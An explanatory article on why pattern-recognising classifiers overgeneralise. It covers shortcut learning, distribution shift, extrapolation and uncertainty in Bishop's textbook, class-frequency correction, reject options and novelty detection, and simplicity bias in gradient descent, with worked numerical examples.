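# Overgeneralisation in pattern-recognising AI: why learned associations fail in unfamiliar and varied situations

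## What it means for a pattern recogniser to overgeneralise

Pattern recognition is the branch of computing that builds programs to sort inputs, such as photographs, X-ray scans or sentences, into categories. Engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match, so they do not have to write the rule that separates the categories. This works very well when new cases resemble the examples. When they do not, the program may overgeneralise, which means it applies an association learned from the examples to cases where that association does not hold.

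*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, produced for three photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, and the researchers had not trained the service, so the reason for the misses is an inference. The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual explanation. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can find cows by detecting grass, but this method fails when a cow is somewhere else.

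### Inputs, labels and features

In the cow case, the input is the photograph, which the program receives as a grid of numbers. A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, called classes. A label is the class name that somebody has attached to an example. A feature is any property of the input that can influence the result, such as a patch of green or the outline of a head. Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the classifier, and a test set, which they hold back to check it.

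A core feature determines the right answer in every setting of interest. Body shape is close to being a core feature for recognising cows. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings, such as grass in photographs of cows. The photograph of a cow on a beach is a conflicting example because the animal's shape suggests "cow" but the missing grass suggests otherwise.

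A system generalises when it applies what it has learned to new cases. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* treats generalisation as a central goal of the field. The most familiar failure of generalisation is overfitting. A classifier overfits when it matches the noise in its training examples, such as a speck of dust on one photograph, and therefore predicts badly even for new examples of the same kind.

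*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) defines overgeneralisation as making over-confident false predictions because the model ignores critical differences. Its examples are the invented facts that language models produce, logical fallacies, and predictions about a person based on the statistics of a demographic group. The opposite fault is undergeneralisation, in which a change in the input, perhaps one too small to see, considerably changes the model's behaviour. For example, a vision system may perform worse when its camera is slightly disturbed. Both definitions take human generalisation as the standard, so somebody has to judge which differences are critical.

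A single shortcut can lead a classifier to apply a label both too broadly and too narrowly. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network may label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. Here the network applies the association between meadows and livestock too broadly. A classifier that relies on the same association fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

### Why a good test score can mislead

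An ordinary test detects overfitting because the classifier does worse on the held-back examples than on the ones it trained on. The same test does not detect a shortcut, because a random split puts the same cue into both sets. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same source.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable numerical units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It did very well on test pictures from the same source, but any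 of the three rules would have worked on those. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, which revealed that it had been using location. People expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

A high average accuracy can hide failure on a subgroup. An invented test set has 500 cows and 500 camels, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. A classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 95% of the pictures right, but it gets all 25 cows on sand wrong. Researchers therefore use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, form the subgroups by combining each class with each spurious attribute, which gives four groups here. Standard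 training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group of 25 in 1,000 has little influence on the outcome.

Collecting more images from the same source does not help much, since cows on sand stay rare in it. Geirhos and colleagues observe that systematic biases persist even in very large and varied datasets. A test set that differs from the training set in a known way does expose a shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows, which passes a test drawn from the same source as its training data but fails on pictures of cows at home.

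### Three ways a situation can exceed a system

One possibility is a new mix of familiar cases. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing systems under realistic changes, treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, countries or groups of users. Each domain has its own typical cases and its own weight in the mixture. In what they call subpopulation shift, every domain in the test also occurs in training, but the weights differ. A classifier that flags toxic online comments may have seen few comments that mention a certain minority, and then meet many of them. A satellite-image task in WILDS, in which the system has to name the use of a piece of land, shows the scale this can reach: accuracy was 55.3% for images from the Americas and 32.8% for images from Africa, although the training set contained both regions. (The test images were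 also taken in later years, so the regional mix was not the only difficulty.)

A situation can also bring inputs of an unfamiliar kind. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalisation when the training and test domains do not overlap, as when a tumour detector trained at some hospitals is used at another. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish further cases using the example of a traffic-sign detector. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the conditions its makers planned for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the detector may have seen too few images to learn it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The beach cow counts as a new mix if the training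 set held a handful of such pictures, and as an unfamiliar input if it held none. Koh and colleagues concede that the border between their two settings is not always clear.

The remaining possibility is an unmeasured variable, one that affects the right answer but is not among the system's inputs. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The model works in the general population but may do badly in a drug rehabilitation facility full of former smokers, because smokers are often underweight and yet have a high risk of heart disease. If the records do not include smoking, the model cannot tell a lean smoker from a lean non-smoker.

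The arithmetic is simple. Write x for the input, y for the label and c for the unmeasured variable. The chance of a label given the input is an average over the values of c:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, c) · p(c|x), summed over all values of c.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of lean non-smokers and 30% of lean smokers have heart disease. In a population where one in ten lean patients smokes, 7.5% of lean patients have heart disease. In a population where eight in ten smoke, 25% do. Smoking is equally dangerous in both populations, so p(y|x, c) is the same, but a model that learned the 7.5% rate from the first would badly underestimate the rate in the second. Training it on more records of the same kind from the first population would only reinforce the 7.5% estimate.

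People can sometimes identify hidden variables that the training data don't record. Srivastava and colleagues asked crowdworkers for additional reasons why an input might lead to its label, and used the answers during training to prepare the model for shifts in the hidden variable. They report improvements of 5 to 10% on a digit-recognition task where the hidden variable was the digit's rotation. The method depends on someone thinking of the right variable beforehand.

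### Distribution shift and its subtypes

All these situations are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases a system trained on and the mix it meets in use. The standard subtypes come from splitting the joint probability of inputs and labels in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does for programs that track what students know:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x) = p(x|y) · p(y)

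Each subtype changes one factor and keeps its partner fixed.

| Subtype | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The chance of each label for a given input | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | How common each class is | What members of each class look like | A disease spreads while its symptoms stay the same |
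| Concept shift | The chance of each label for a given input | How common each kind of input is | Doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension |

Usage varies more than the table suggests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the same scheme to large general-purpose models, defines concept shift as a change in the relation between input and label, whether or not the inputs also change. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift and "prior probability shift" as another name for label shift. It also notes the criticism that neither assumption alone is sufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine the two. According to *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024), an unobserved factor can also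 mix the subtypes by altering both the inputs and their relation to the labels. The rehabilitation facility fits that description because its patients are leaner and their leanness relates differently to the label.

The subtypes differ in whether the best possible classifier stays the best after the shift. Srivastava and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, the best possible classifier for the training population is also the best for any subpopulation of it above a set minimum size. A real classifier only approximates that ideal, and it can score well on average by being roughly right where most of the training cases lie, so a change in the inputs may still expose a shortcut. Under concept shift, even the ideal classifier goes out of date. Which shift is more common seems to depend on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes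 the prevalence of input shifts in computer vision to the consistency of human labels across images. In tables of records, however, the relation between input and label often changes because of missing variables and hidden confounders (outside factors that distort the relation).

A shift in the data does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of WILDS because the shifts in them did not lower performance appreciably, including driving images from different locations and product reviews from different periods. Because the ten datasets in WILDS were selected for harmful shifts, they can't be used to estimate how often shifts in the world are harmful.

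### Two senses of "discrimination"

In the technical sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart, and a classifier that couldn't do this would be useless. A classifier discriminates wrongly when it separates things that should be treated alike or fails to separate things that differ. This kind of error need not involve injustice, as when a classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel.

In the everyday sense, discrimination is the unfair treatment of people as members of a group. A wrong discrimination becomes unfair when it puts members of a social group at a disadvantage in a decision that matters to them, because of a difference irrelevant to that decision. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed to pick strong candidates from their résumés. The tool had learned from earlier human decisions and favoured men, so it would rate an equally able man and woman differently.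 Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. Unfairness can also arise from treating people too much alike, as when a system applies a group's average to each of its members, or applies a rule that fits only the majority to a minority.

The two problems only partly overlap, and Geirhos and colleagues trace only some unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcuts. If past recruiters preferred men, a tool that prefers men predicts the recruiters' choices correctly and will do well on a test scored against those choices. The fault then lies in the labels, which record what recruiters did rather than how good the applicants were.

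### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how and why such failures happen comes from theory, controlled experiments, audits and incident reports. Theory can prove what follows from stated assumptions. Ilievski and colleagues describe three mathematical theories of generalisation, which mainly cover new data from the same source as the training data. Beyond that, no guarantee exists for the general case. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound a model's error in a new setting by its error in the old one plus a measure of the shift. It allows the same input to carry different labels, so the theory can account for hidden variables. A bound of this kind puts an upper limit on the error but does not predict which cue a particular network will pick up.

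Controlled experiments can identify the cue a model relies on because the researcher changes only one thing, such as the background. However, their findings may not transfer to real data. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset consistently made them less robust on real satellite images.

An audit counts a finished system's errors separately for different groups of cases or people. It can show that error rates differ between groups and by how much, but often not why. An incident report describes one failure in actual use, sometimes in great detail. It proves that the failure can happen outside a laboratory, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody reports the cases that went well.

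Only a comparison on the same cases can show whether machines overgeneralise more than people do, and even then equal scores may come from different methods. In a review, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The story came from a personal communication, so it is an illustration more than a finding, but it shows why researchers are interested in test images whose cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People and machines that agree on every ordinary photograph may disagree on such an image.

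## What Bishop's 2006 textbook implies about unfamiliar situations

Much of the theory behind these failures is elementary statistics, and Bishop (2006) covers most of it in the first chapter of *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. He writes about generalisation and warns at length about over-fitting, but does not use the word "overgeneralisation" in his discussions of curve fitting, high-dimensional data or decisions. His examples also tend to stop short of unfamiliar situations. The implications for those situations are therefore inferences drawn by extending his examples, not claims he makes.

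### What the training examples leave out

Bishop's first worked example is recognising handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. Bishop points out that in practice the training data can include only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

A classifier therefore has to give almost all of its answers for inputs that were not among its training examples, using some assumption about how the answers in those examples extend to other inputs. The same procedure produces generalisation where the assumption holds and overgeneralisation where it is false.

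The examples also omit information about each individual case. Measured values usually scatter around the underlying pattern, and statisticians call this scatter noise. Bishop says that noise can come from truly random processes such as radioactive decay, but more typically comes from sources of variability that nobody observed. A model treats the effects of these unobserved sources as chance.

Engineers discard further information themselves. Before training, they usually transform the raw inputs into a form that is easier to handle, which Bishop calls pre-processing. With digits, they shift and rescale each image to fit a box of fixed size, which removes irrelevant differences in position and scale. In fast face detection, they may replace the pixels with average brightness values over rectangles. Bishop warns that accuracy can suffer if the discarded information matters. Rescaling is harmless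 for digits, but if somebody reuses it for letters, a capital C and a small c become nearly the same image, and no later training can separate them.

### Following a fitted curve past its data

Most of what Bishop says about over-fitting rests on one artificial problem. He takes ten values of x, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, computes sin(2πx) for each, and adds a little random noise to get the target values t. The task is to recover the curve from the ten points. He fits polynomials of the form

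y(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_M x^M

by choosing the coefficients w that make the sum of the squared gaps between y and t as small as possible. M is the order of the polynomial. A straight line (M = 1) fits poorly. A cubic (M = 3) follows the sine wave well. A ninth-order polynomial has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten points exactly, and it swings wildly between them, especially near the ends of the range. This is over-fitting.

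To measure how well each polynomial generalises, Bishop generates 100 test points by the same procedure with fresh noise. Orders 3 to 8 have small test errors, but the error for order 9 is very large. He then shows that the ninth-order curve overfits less with more data or with regularisation, which adds a penalty (λ/2)(w₀² + w₁² + … + w_M²) to the quantity being minimised and so discourages large coefficients. With a suitable λ, the ninth-order curve again comes close to the sine wave.

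All of this happens between 0 and 1. Because Bishop prints the coefficients, anyone can work out what the same curves do elsewhere. The cubic has the coefficients 0.31, 7.99, −25.43 and 17.37. (Some copies of the book head this column "M = 6", which Svensén and Bishop (2011), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Errata and Additional Comments*, correct to "M = 3".) At x = 1.25 it gives

0.31 + 7.99(1.25) − 25.43(1.25)² + 17.37(1.25)³ ≈ 4.5

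although the true value is 1. The other figures come from the same kind of sum.

| x | True value | Straight line | Cubic | Ninth order | Ninth order with penalty (ln λ = −18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −0.13 | −0.67 | −0.85 | −0.61 |
| 1.25 | 1 | −0.77 | 4.5 | about 3,400 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.1 | 13.7 | about 76,000 | 432 |

A sine wave always stays between −1 and 1, so an answer of 13.7 is impossible. The penalised ninth-order curve is about as good as the cubic inside the range of the data, but its error at x = 1.5 is more than thirty times larger. Regularisation fixed the over-fitting, but extrapolation (prediction beyond the range of the data) was still badly wrong. The straight line fits worse than the cubic inside the range but comes closer at both outside points. This is mostly luck, since the line keeps falling and reaches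 about −12 at x = 10.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. With unlimited noise-free data between 0 and 1, the best-fitting cubic gives 0.98 at x = 0.25 but 17.8 at x = 1.5, a worse prediction than that of the cubic fitted to ten noisy points. Data inside the range determine which cubic fits best there, but contain no information about whether a cubic is the right kind of curve elsewhere. Bishop's test set can't reveal the problem either, because its inputs come from the same range as the training inputs. The ordinary test pictures in the stars-and-moons problem could not reveal the network's reliance on location for the same reason.

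A model that is wrong outside its range would do less damage if it also reported a large uncertainty there. The Bayesian methods that Bishop favours can report uncertainty, because they keep a whole probability distribution over the coefficients instead of one best set. In chapter 3, Bishop gives the variance of a prediction at x as

σ²(x) = 1/β + φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

Here 1/β is the variance of the noise, φ(x) lists the values at x of the fixed building-block functions that the model combines, and S describes the remaining uncertainty about their coefficients. If the building blocks are bell-shaped bumps, every entry of φ(x) shrinks towards zero far from the bumps, so the second term vanishes and only the noise remains. Bishop remarks that such a model "becomes very confident in its predictions when extrapolating", which he calls generally undesirable. If the building blocks are powers of x, the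 entries of φ(x) grow instead, and so does the reported uncertainty. This difference comes from the choice of functions, regardless of how the true curve behaves there.

Bishop says that another Bayesian method, the Gaussian process, avoids this false confidence. He also cautions that a Bayesian approach relies on assumptions about the form of the model and can mislead if they are wrong. His proof that Bayesian comparison favours the correct model on average requires the correct model to be among the candidates. The curve-fitting problem does not meet this condition, because the candidates are polynomials and the true curve is a sine wave.

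### How thinly examples cover a space of many measurements

With many input variables, the data are spread far more thinly than with one, and it is harder to see where they end. Bishop illustrates this with a pipeline that carries oil, water and gas. Each case consists of 12 measurements of how much the mixture weakens gamma rays along narrow beams, and the task is to identify which of three geometrical arrangements the materials have formed.

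Bishop considers a simple method that cuts the range of each measurement into intervals, dividing the space of possible inputs into cells. A new case gets the most common label among the training cases in its cell. With ten intervals per measurement, two measurements give a manageable 100 cells, but all 12 give 10^12, and a billion training cases would leave at least 99.9% of those empty. This exponential growth in the number of cells is one form of what he, following Richard Bellman, calls the curse of dimensionality.

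Polynomials also have this problem, though less severely. Bishop shows that the number of coefficients in a cubic grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables. Counting each combination of variables once, a cubic has 4 coefficients in one variable, 455 in 12 variables, and about 81 million in the 784 pixels of a digit image.

Bishop adds that intuitions from three-dimensional space can fail badly in higher dimensions. In D dimensions, the outer layer of thickness ε in a sphere of radius 1 contains a fraction 1 − (1 − ε)^D of the sphere's volume. When ε is 0.1, this layer contains 27% of the volume in three dimensions and 72% in twelve.

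A similar calculation suggests that some extrapolation is routine. Take 100 training cases and one new case from the same source. On any one measurement, the new case is equally likely to hold any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or the lowest. If 12 measurements are independent of one another, the chance that the new case falls outside the range of the training cases on at least one of them is

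1 − (99/101)^12 ≈ 0.21

Even without distribution shift, about a fifth of ordinary cases would lie beyond what the system has seen in at least one respect, and with 784 independent measurements, nearly every case would.

### Why learning works anyway, and when it stops working

Bishop gives two reasons why pattern recognition succeeds despite the curse of dimensionality. One is that input values such as pixels or gamma-ray readings are not independent of one another, so real data often occupy a region with far fewer effective dimensions than the input has numbers. His example is a camera above a conveyor belt carrying identical flat objects. Each image may contain thousands of pixels, but the images differ only in the object's position, which takes two numbers to describe, and its orientation, which takes one. All the images therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the space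 of possible images. If the task is to report the orientation, only one of the three dimensions matters.

The other reason is smoothness. A small change in the input usually produces only a small change in the right answer, at least locally, so a method can predict the answer for a new case by interpolating between nearby training cases.

Bishop offers these as reasons for success and does not dwell on the limits they imply. The conveyor-belt images stay on their three-dimensional surface only while nothing else varies. If someone tilts the camera, or a second object overlaps the first, the new images lie off that surface, in a region where the training set contains no examples.

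Low effective dimension also causes a less visible failure when two properties vary together only because of how someone collected the training data. Let s be how cow-like the shape in a photograph is and b how grassy the background is, and suppose s = b in every training picture. The rules y = s, y = b and y = 2s − b then give identical answers in training. For a cow on a beach, with s = 1 and b = 0, they give 1, 0 and 2. The low dimension of the training data makes learning easy, but it also makes it impossible to tell the core feature, shape, from the shortcut, background, using those data. The rule a network learns depends partly on the order in which it learns features.

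The smoothness assumption fails when a small change in the input should change the answer, as when two short strokes turn a 3 into an 8. A method that relies on near neighbours may then treat two different cases as alike. The assumption also doesn't help with predictions far from the training data. The sine wave is smooth, but x = 1.5 is half the width of the training range from the nearest training point, and there are no training points beyond it to interpolate from.

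*Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, a 2024 textbook by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop, puts less emphasis than the 2006 book on fixed building-block functions and more on deep networks, which learn their own functions from the data and can therefore adapt to the low-dimensional region where the data lie. It also covers double descent, in which the test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls as the model grows larger. Adding coefficients can therefore sometimes help, contrary to the simplest reading of the ninth-order polynomial example. This is consistent with Bishop's remark in the 2006 book that the number of parameters is not necessarily the best measure of a model's complexity. However, double descent concerns test examples from the same source as the training examples, so it gives no reason to trust the curve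 at x = 1.5.

### When the change is in something nobody measured

A model may also go wrong on an input that sits in the middle of its training data. The heart-disease example showed how: the model learns an average over the unmeasured variable, weighted by how common each of its values was in the training data. That average follows from the two rules of probability on which Bishop builds the whole book. With t for the answer, x for the measured input and z for the unmeasured variable, the product rule gives

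p(t, z|x) = p(t|x, z) · p(z|x)

and the sum rule says to add this up over all values of z to get p(t|x).

Suppose that for one particular x the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 when z = 0 and 0.1 when z = 1. If z = 1 in 1% of the training cases, the model learns

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

In a new setting where z = 1 in half of the cases, the true probability for the same x is 0.5, but the classifier still outputs 0.892. Its "yes" answers, which were wrong 10.8% of the time in the old setting, are now wrong half the time. Where z = 1 in 90% of cases, the output is still 0.892 and the "yes" answers are wrong 82% of the time.

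Retraining on data from the new setting would correct the probability to 0.5, but that probability is almost useless. Only measuring z can recover the lost information, and somebody who could see z would be right 90% of the time in every one of these settings.

Bishop's analysis of squared error separates the same two losses. For a prediction y at a given x,

average squared error = (y − average of t)² + variance of t

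where the average and the variance are those of t given x. Bishop describes the second term as noise and as the irreducible minimum of the loss. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance is 0.892 × 0.108 ≈ 0.096 in the old setting and 0.25 in the one where z is evenly split. The outdated prediction adds (0.892 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.154, so the total error rises from 0.096 to about 0.40. The irreducible part has more than doubled although the input is the same. It is irreducible only for a given set of measurements in a given population.

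Adding a measurement is the obvious remedy, but it can make a system overconfident if the measurements are wrongly treated as independent. Bishop describes how to combine a system that reads X-rays with another that reads blood tests. If the two kinds of measurement are independent within each class, the rule is to multiply the two probabilities for each class, divide by how common the class is, and rescale the results to add up to one. When the classes are equally common and each system gives 0.9 for cancer, the combined probability is 81/82, or about 0.99. If an unmeasured condition, such as an inflammation, affects both tests, they are not independent. In the extreme case where the second test repeats the first, the rule would still give 0.99, but the right answer is 0.9. Bishop states the independence condition explicitly and covers methods that don't require it in later chapters.

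### Correcting for how common each class is

A classifier can be adjusted without retraining when the classes become more or less common. Bishop considers a system that screens for cancer in a population where 1 X-ray in 1,000 shows the disease. A classifier that labelled every X-ray "normal" would be 99.9% accurate. Even a large training set from this population would contain few cancers, and too narrow a range of them for the system to generalise well. Engineers can instead train on equal numbers of cancer and normal X-rays, then correct the resulting probabilities. They divide each class probability by that class's share of the training set, multiply it by the class's share of the population, and rescale the results to add up to one.

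Suppose that the system gives an X-ray a cancer probability of 0.9 after balanced training.

- Cancer: 0.9 ÷ 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0018
- Normal: 0.1 ÷ 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.1998
- Corrected probability of cancer: 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.1998) ≈ 0.009

The probability of cancer falls from 90% to about 0.9%. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the same image would indicate a 50% probability. Applying the training set's 90% in either setting would overgeneralise that figure.

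The best decision depends on the loss from each kind of mistake as well as on the corrected probability. Bishop's example assigns a loss of 1,000 to calling a cancer patient healthy and a loss of 1 to the opposite mistake. At a corrected probability of 0.9%, calling the image normal has an expected loss of about 8.9, and calling it cancer about 0.99, so "cancer" remains the better decision. If a missed cancer counted only 50 times as much as a false alarm, "normal" would be the better decision at the corrected probability, but "cancer" would still be better at the uncorrected one.

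Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, had already recommended this correction, and noted that the frequencies for the general population can come from medical statistics, so no one has to collect the corresponding images. In the same paper he warned against the common trick of giving a network extra training on the examples it gets wrong, because this changes the effective mix of the training data and makes the network's probabilities less likely to be correct. The correction also requires a system that outputs probabilities rather than only a class name.

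The correction's main limitation is its assumption that only the frequency of each class changes while its appearance stays the same, which is known as pure label shift. If the training images came from hospital patients with advanced tumours, but screening finds mostly small ones, cancer looks different in the new setting and the assumption fails. The calculation will still produce a probability, with no indication that it is wrong.

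### Declining to decide

A system may do better not to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Bishop describes a rule for this called the reject option. The user sets a threshold θ, and the system declines any input whose highest class probability is θ or less. A threshold of 1 rejects everything, and with K classes a threshold below 1/K rejects nothing. In his medical example, the machine classifies the clear X-rays and a human expert classifies the ambiguous ones. How accurately people classify such cases has to be tested separately.

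A simple case shows both the value of the rule and its blind spot. Let there be one measurement x and two equally common classes, each with bell-shaped (Gaussian) values of variance 1, centred on +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. A formula in Bishop's 1995 paper then gives the probability of class 1 as

p(class 1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

With a threshold of 0.9, the system rejects every x between about −1.1 and 1.1. This works as intended on ordinary cases. Without rejection, the best possible classifier is wrong 16% of the time. With rejection, it is wrong on just under 4% of the cases it accepts, but it rejects about 52% of all cases.

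| x | Highest class probability | Probability density of x | Decision at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 | Reject |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | Accept |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Accept |

The system declines x = 1, the very centre of class 1, but assigns x = 10 to class 1 with near certainty. An input of 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of class 1, the nearer class, and practically no member of either class would produce it. It may come from a broken sensor or from a third class that the training set lacked. The probability is so high because the formula only compares the two classes, and an input of 10 is extremely improbable under class 1 but about 485 million times less probable under class 2. The reject option catches inputs that are ambiguous between the known classes, but it does not test whether an input is unfamiliar.

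For unfamiliar inputs, Bishop points to novelty detection, also called outlier detection, which uses the density p(x) to measure how probable an input is under a model of the training inputs, whatever its class. In the example, p(x) is about 0.24 at x = 0.1 and vanishingly small at x = 10, so almost any cut-off would flag x = 10 and pass x = 0.1. The two methods complement each other here, and a carefully designed system would use both.

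Bishop had proposed a procedure of this type in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and demonstrated a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko, in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), modelled "normal" states with several Gaussian distributions and used a threshold to flag departures from them. They applied this method to detecting epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

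Novelty detection is harder than one-dimensional examples suggest. Bishop notes that modelling the full distribution can waste computation and require too much data if the only aim is to classify. A system can instead learn class probabilities directly, without modelling p(x), but it then lacks the quantity that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

Low density is also an imperfect sign of novelty. Bishop shows that in many dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell some way from its centre. For 784 independent measurements, each with variance 1, the shell is about 28 units from the centre. Density is highest at the centre, so a density cut-off would accept an input there, even though the training set would contain nothing like it. Bishop's formula for changing variables also implies that an input's density depends on the engineer's choice of units and transformations.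 For example, a density cut-off can flag different cases if the engineer uses the logarithm of a measurement instead of the measurement itself.

Neither method can detect a change in an unmeasured variable when x looks ordinary. Both compute their result from x alone, so they return the same result for the same x, however much the right answer has changed. In the earlier example the model gives 0.892, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject the case and a threshold of 0.85 would accept it, whether z = 1 in 1% of cases or in half of them. The density p(x) can also be identical in the two settings. Detecting the change requires information from outside the input, such as a measurement of z or a record of how a sample of the cases turned out.

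## Why the easiest association is learned first

When grass and the shape of a cow appear together in every training picture, the training procedure determines which one the network relies on. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. It starts from small weights (the network's adjustable numbers), measures the error on the training examples with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these last two steps many times.

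At each training step, the weights that lower the loss most steeply change the most, so the model first learns the feature that reduces the error fastest. That feature may not be the most reliable one, even on the training examples. An association forms "too quickly" when the model comes to rely on it before it has learned a better one. Researchers call the resulting tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature simplicity bias.

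### A worked example with two features

Suppose that the label y is either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The shortcut has size 3 and agrees with y in 90% of cases, so it is 3y in nine cases out of ten and −3y in the tenth. The classifier computes a score

f = w_s · (shortcut) + w_c · (core feature)

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training minimises the average of the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which is small when the score has the right sign and is large in size.

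Both weights start at zero. At that point, the pull on each weight is half the average of y times the feature:

- Shortcut: ½ × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2
- Core feature: ½ × 1 = 0.5

The learning rate is a number that multiplies each step. With a learning rate of 1, the weights after one step are 1.2 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the core feature. An ordinary example with y = +1 then scores 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1, which is correct. A conflicting example with y = +1 scores −3.6 + 0.5 = −3.1, which is wrong. The shortcut has more than twice the core feature's weight, even though it is wrong in a tenth of cases and the core feature is never wrong. Its weight grows faster because the shortcut is larger, so a small change in its weight moves every score three times as far as the same change in the core feature's weight.

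Further steps change the picture.

| Step | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Score of a conflicting example (y = +1) | Accuracy on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | −3.10 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.61 | −2.26 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | −0.75 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.49 | 1.44 | −0.03 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.53 | +0.10 | 100% |

After the first step, the model fits the ordinary examples well, so most of the remaining error comes from the conflicting ones. Further training on these lowers the shortcut weight and raises the core weight. With unlimited training, the core weight grows without bound because the core feature alone separates the two classes. The shortcut weight levels off at about 0.37, so the shortcut's influence becomes negligible by comparison.

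The accuracy stays at 90% for nine steps while the loss falls from 0.33 to 0.12. An engineer who stopped training when the accuracy levelled off would keep a model that gets every conflicting example wrong.

If the shortcut agrees with the label in every training example, no amount of training helps. Every step moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and they keep that ratio. With weights of 3k and k, a conflicting example with y = +1 scores −9k + k = −8k. Longer training increases k, which only raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

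### Predictive features and available features

The shortcut's lead disappears if its size is 1 instead of 3. The first step then gives the shortcut a weight of 0.4 and the core feature a weight of 0.5, so a conflicting example scores +0.1 and is classified correctly. The shortcut is as reliable as before but harder for the training procedure to pick up.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, and it explains why models use some features more than their predictivity alone would justify. The paper varies availability in two ways. Amplification makes a feature larger or repeats it, like the factor of 3 above. Nesting hides a feature behind a series of nonlinear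 transformations that the model has to undo.

The experiments testing this used artificial data with 100 numbers per input and 3,200 training examples. Bias was measured as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier, because some reliance on a shortcut is sensible when the core feature is itself imperfect. The core feature was 90% predictive. Networks relied more on the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and when it was available enough, they did so even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times, deeper networks showed more bias than shallow ones.

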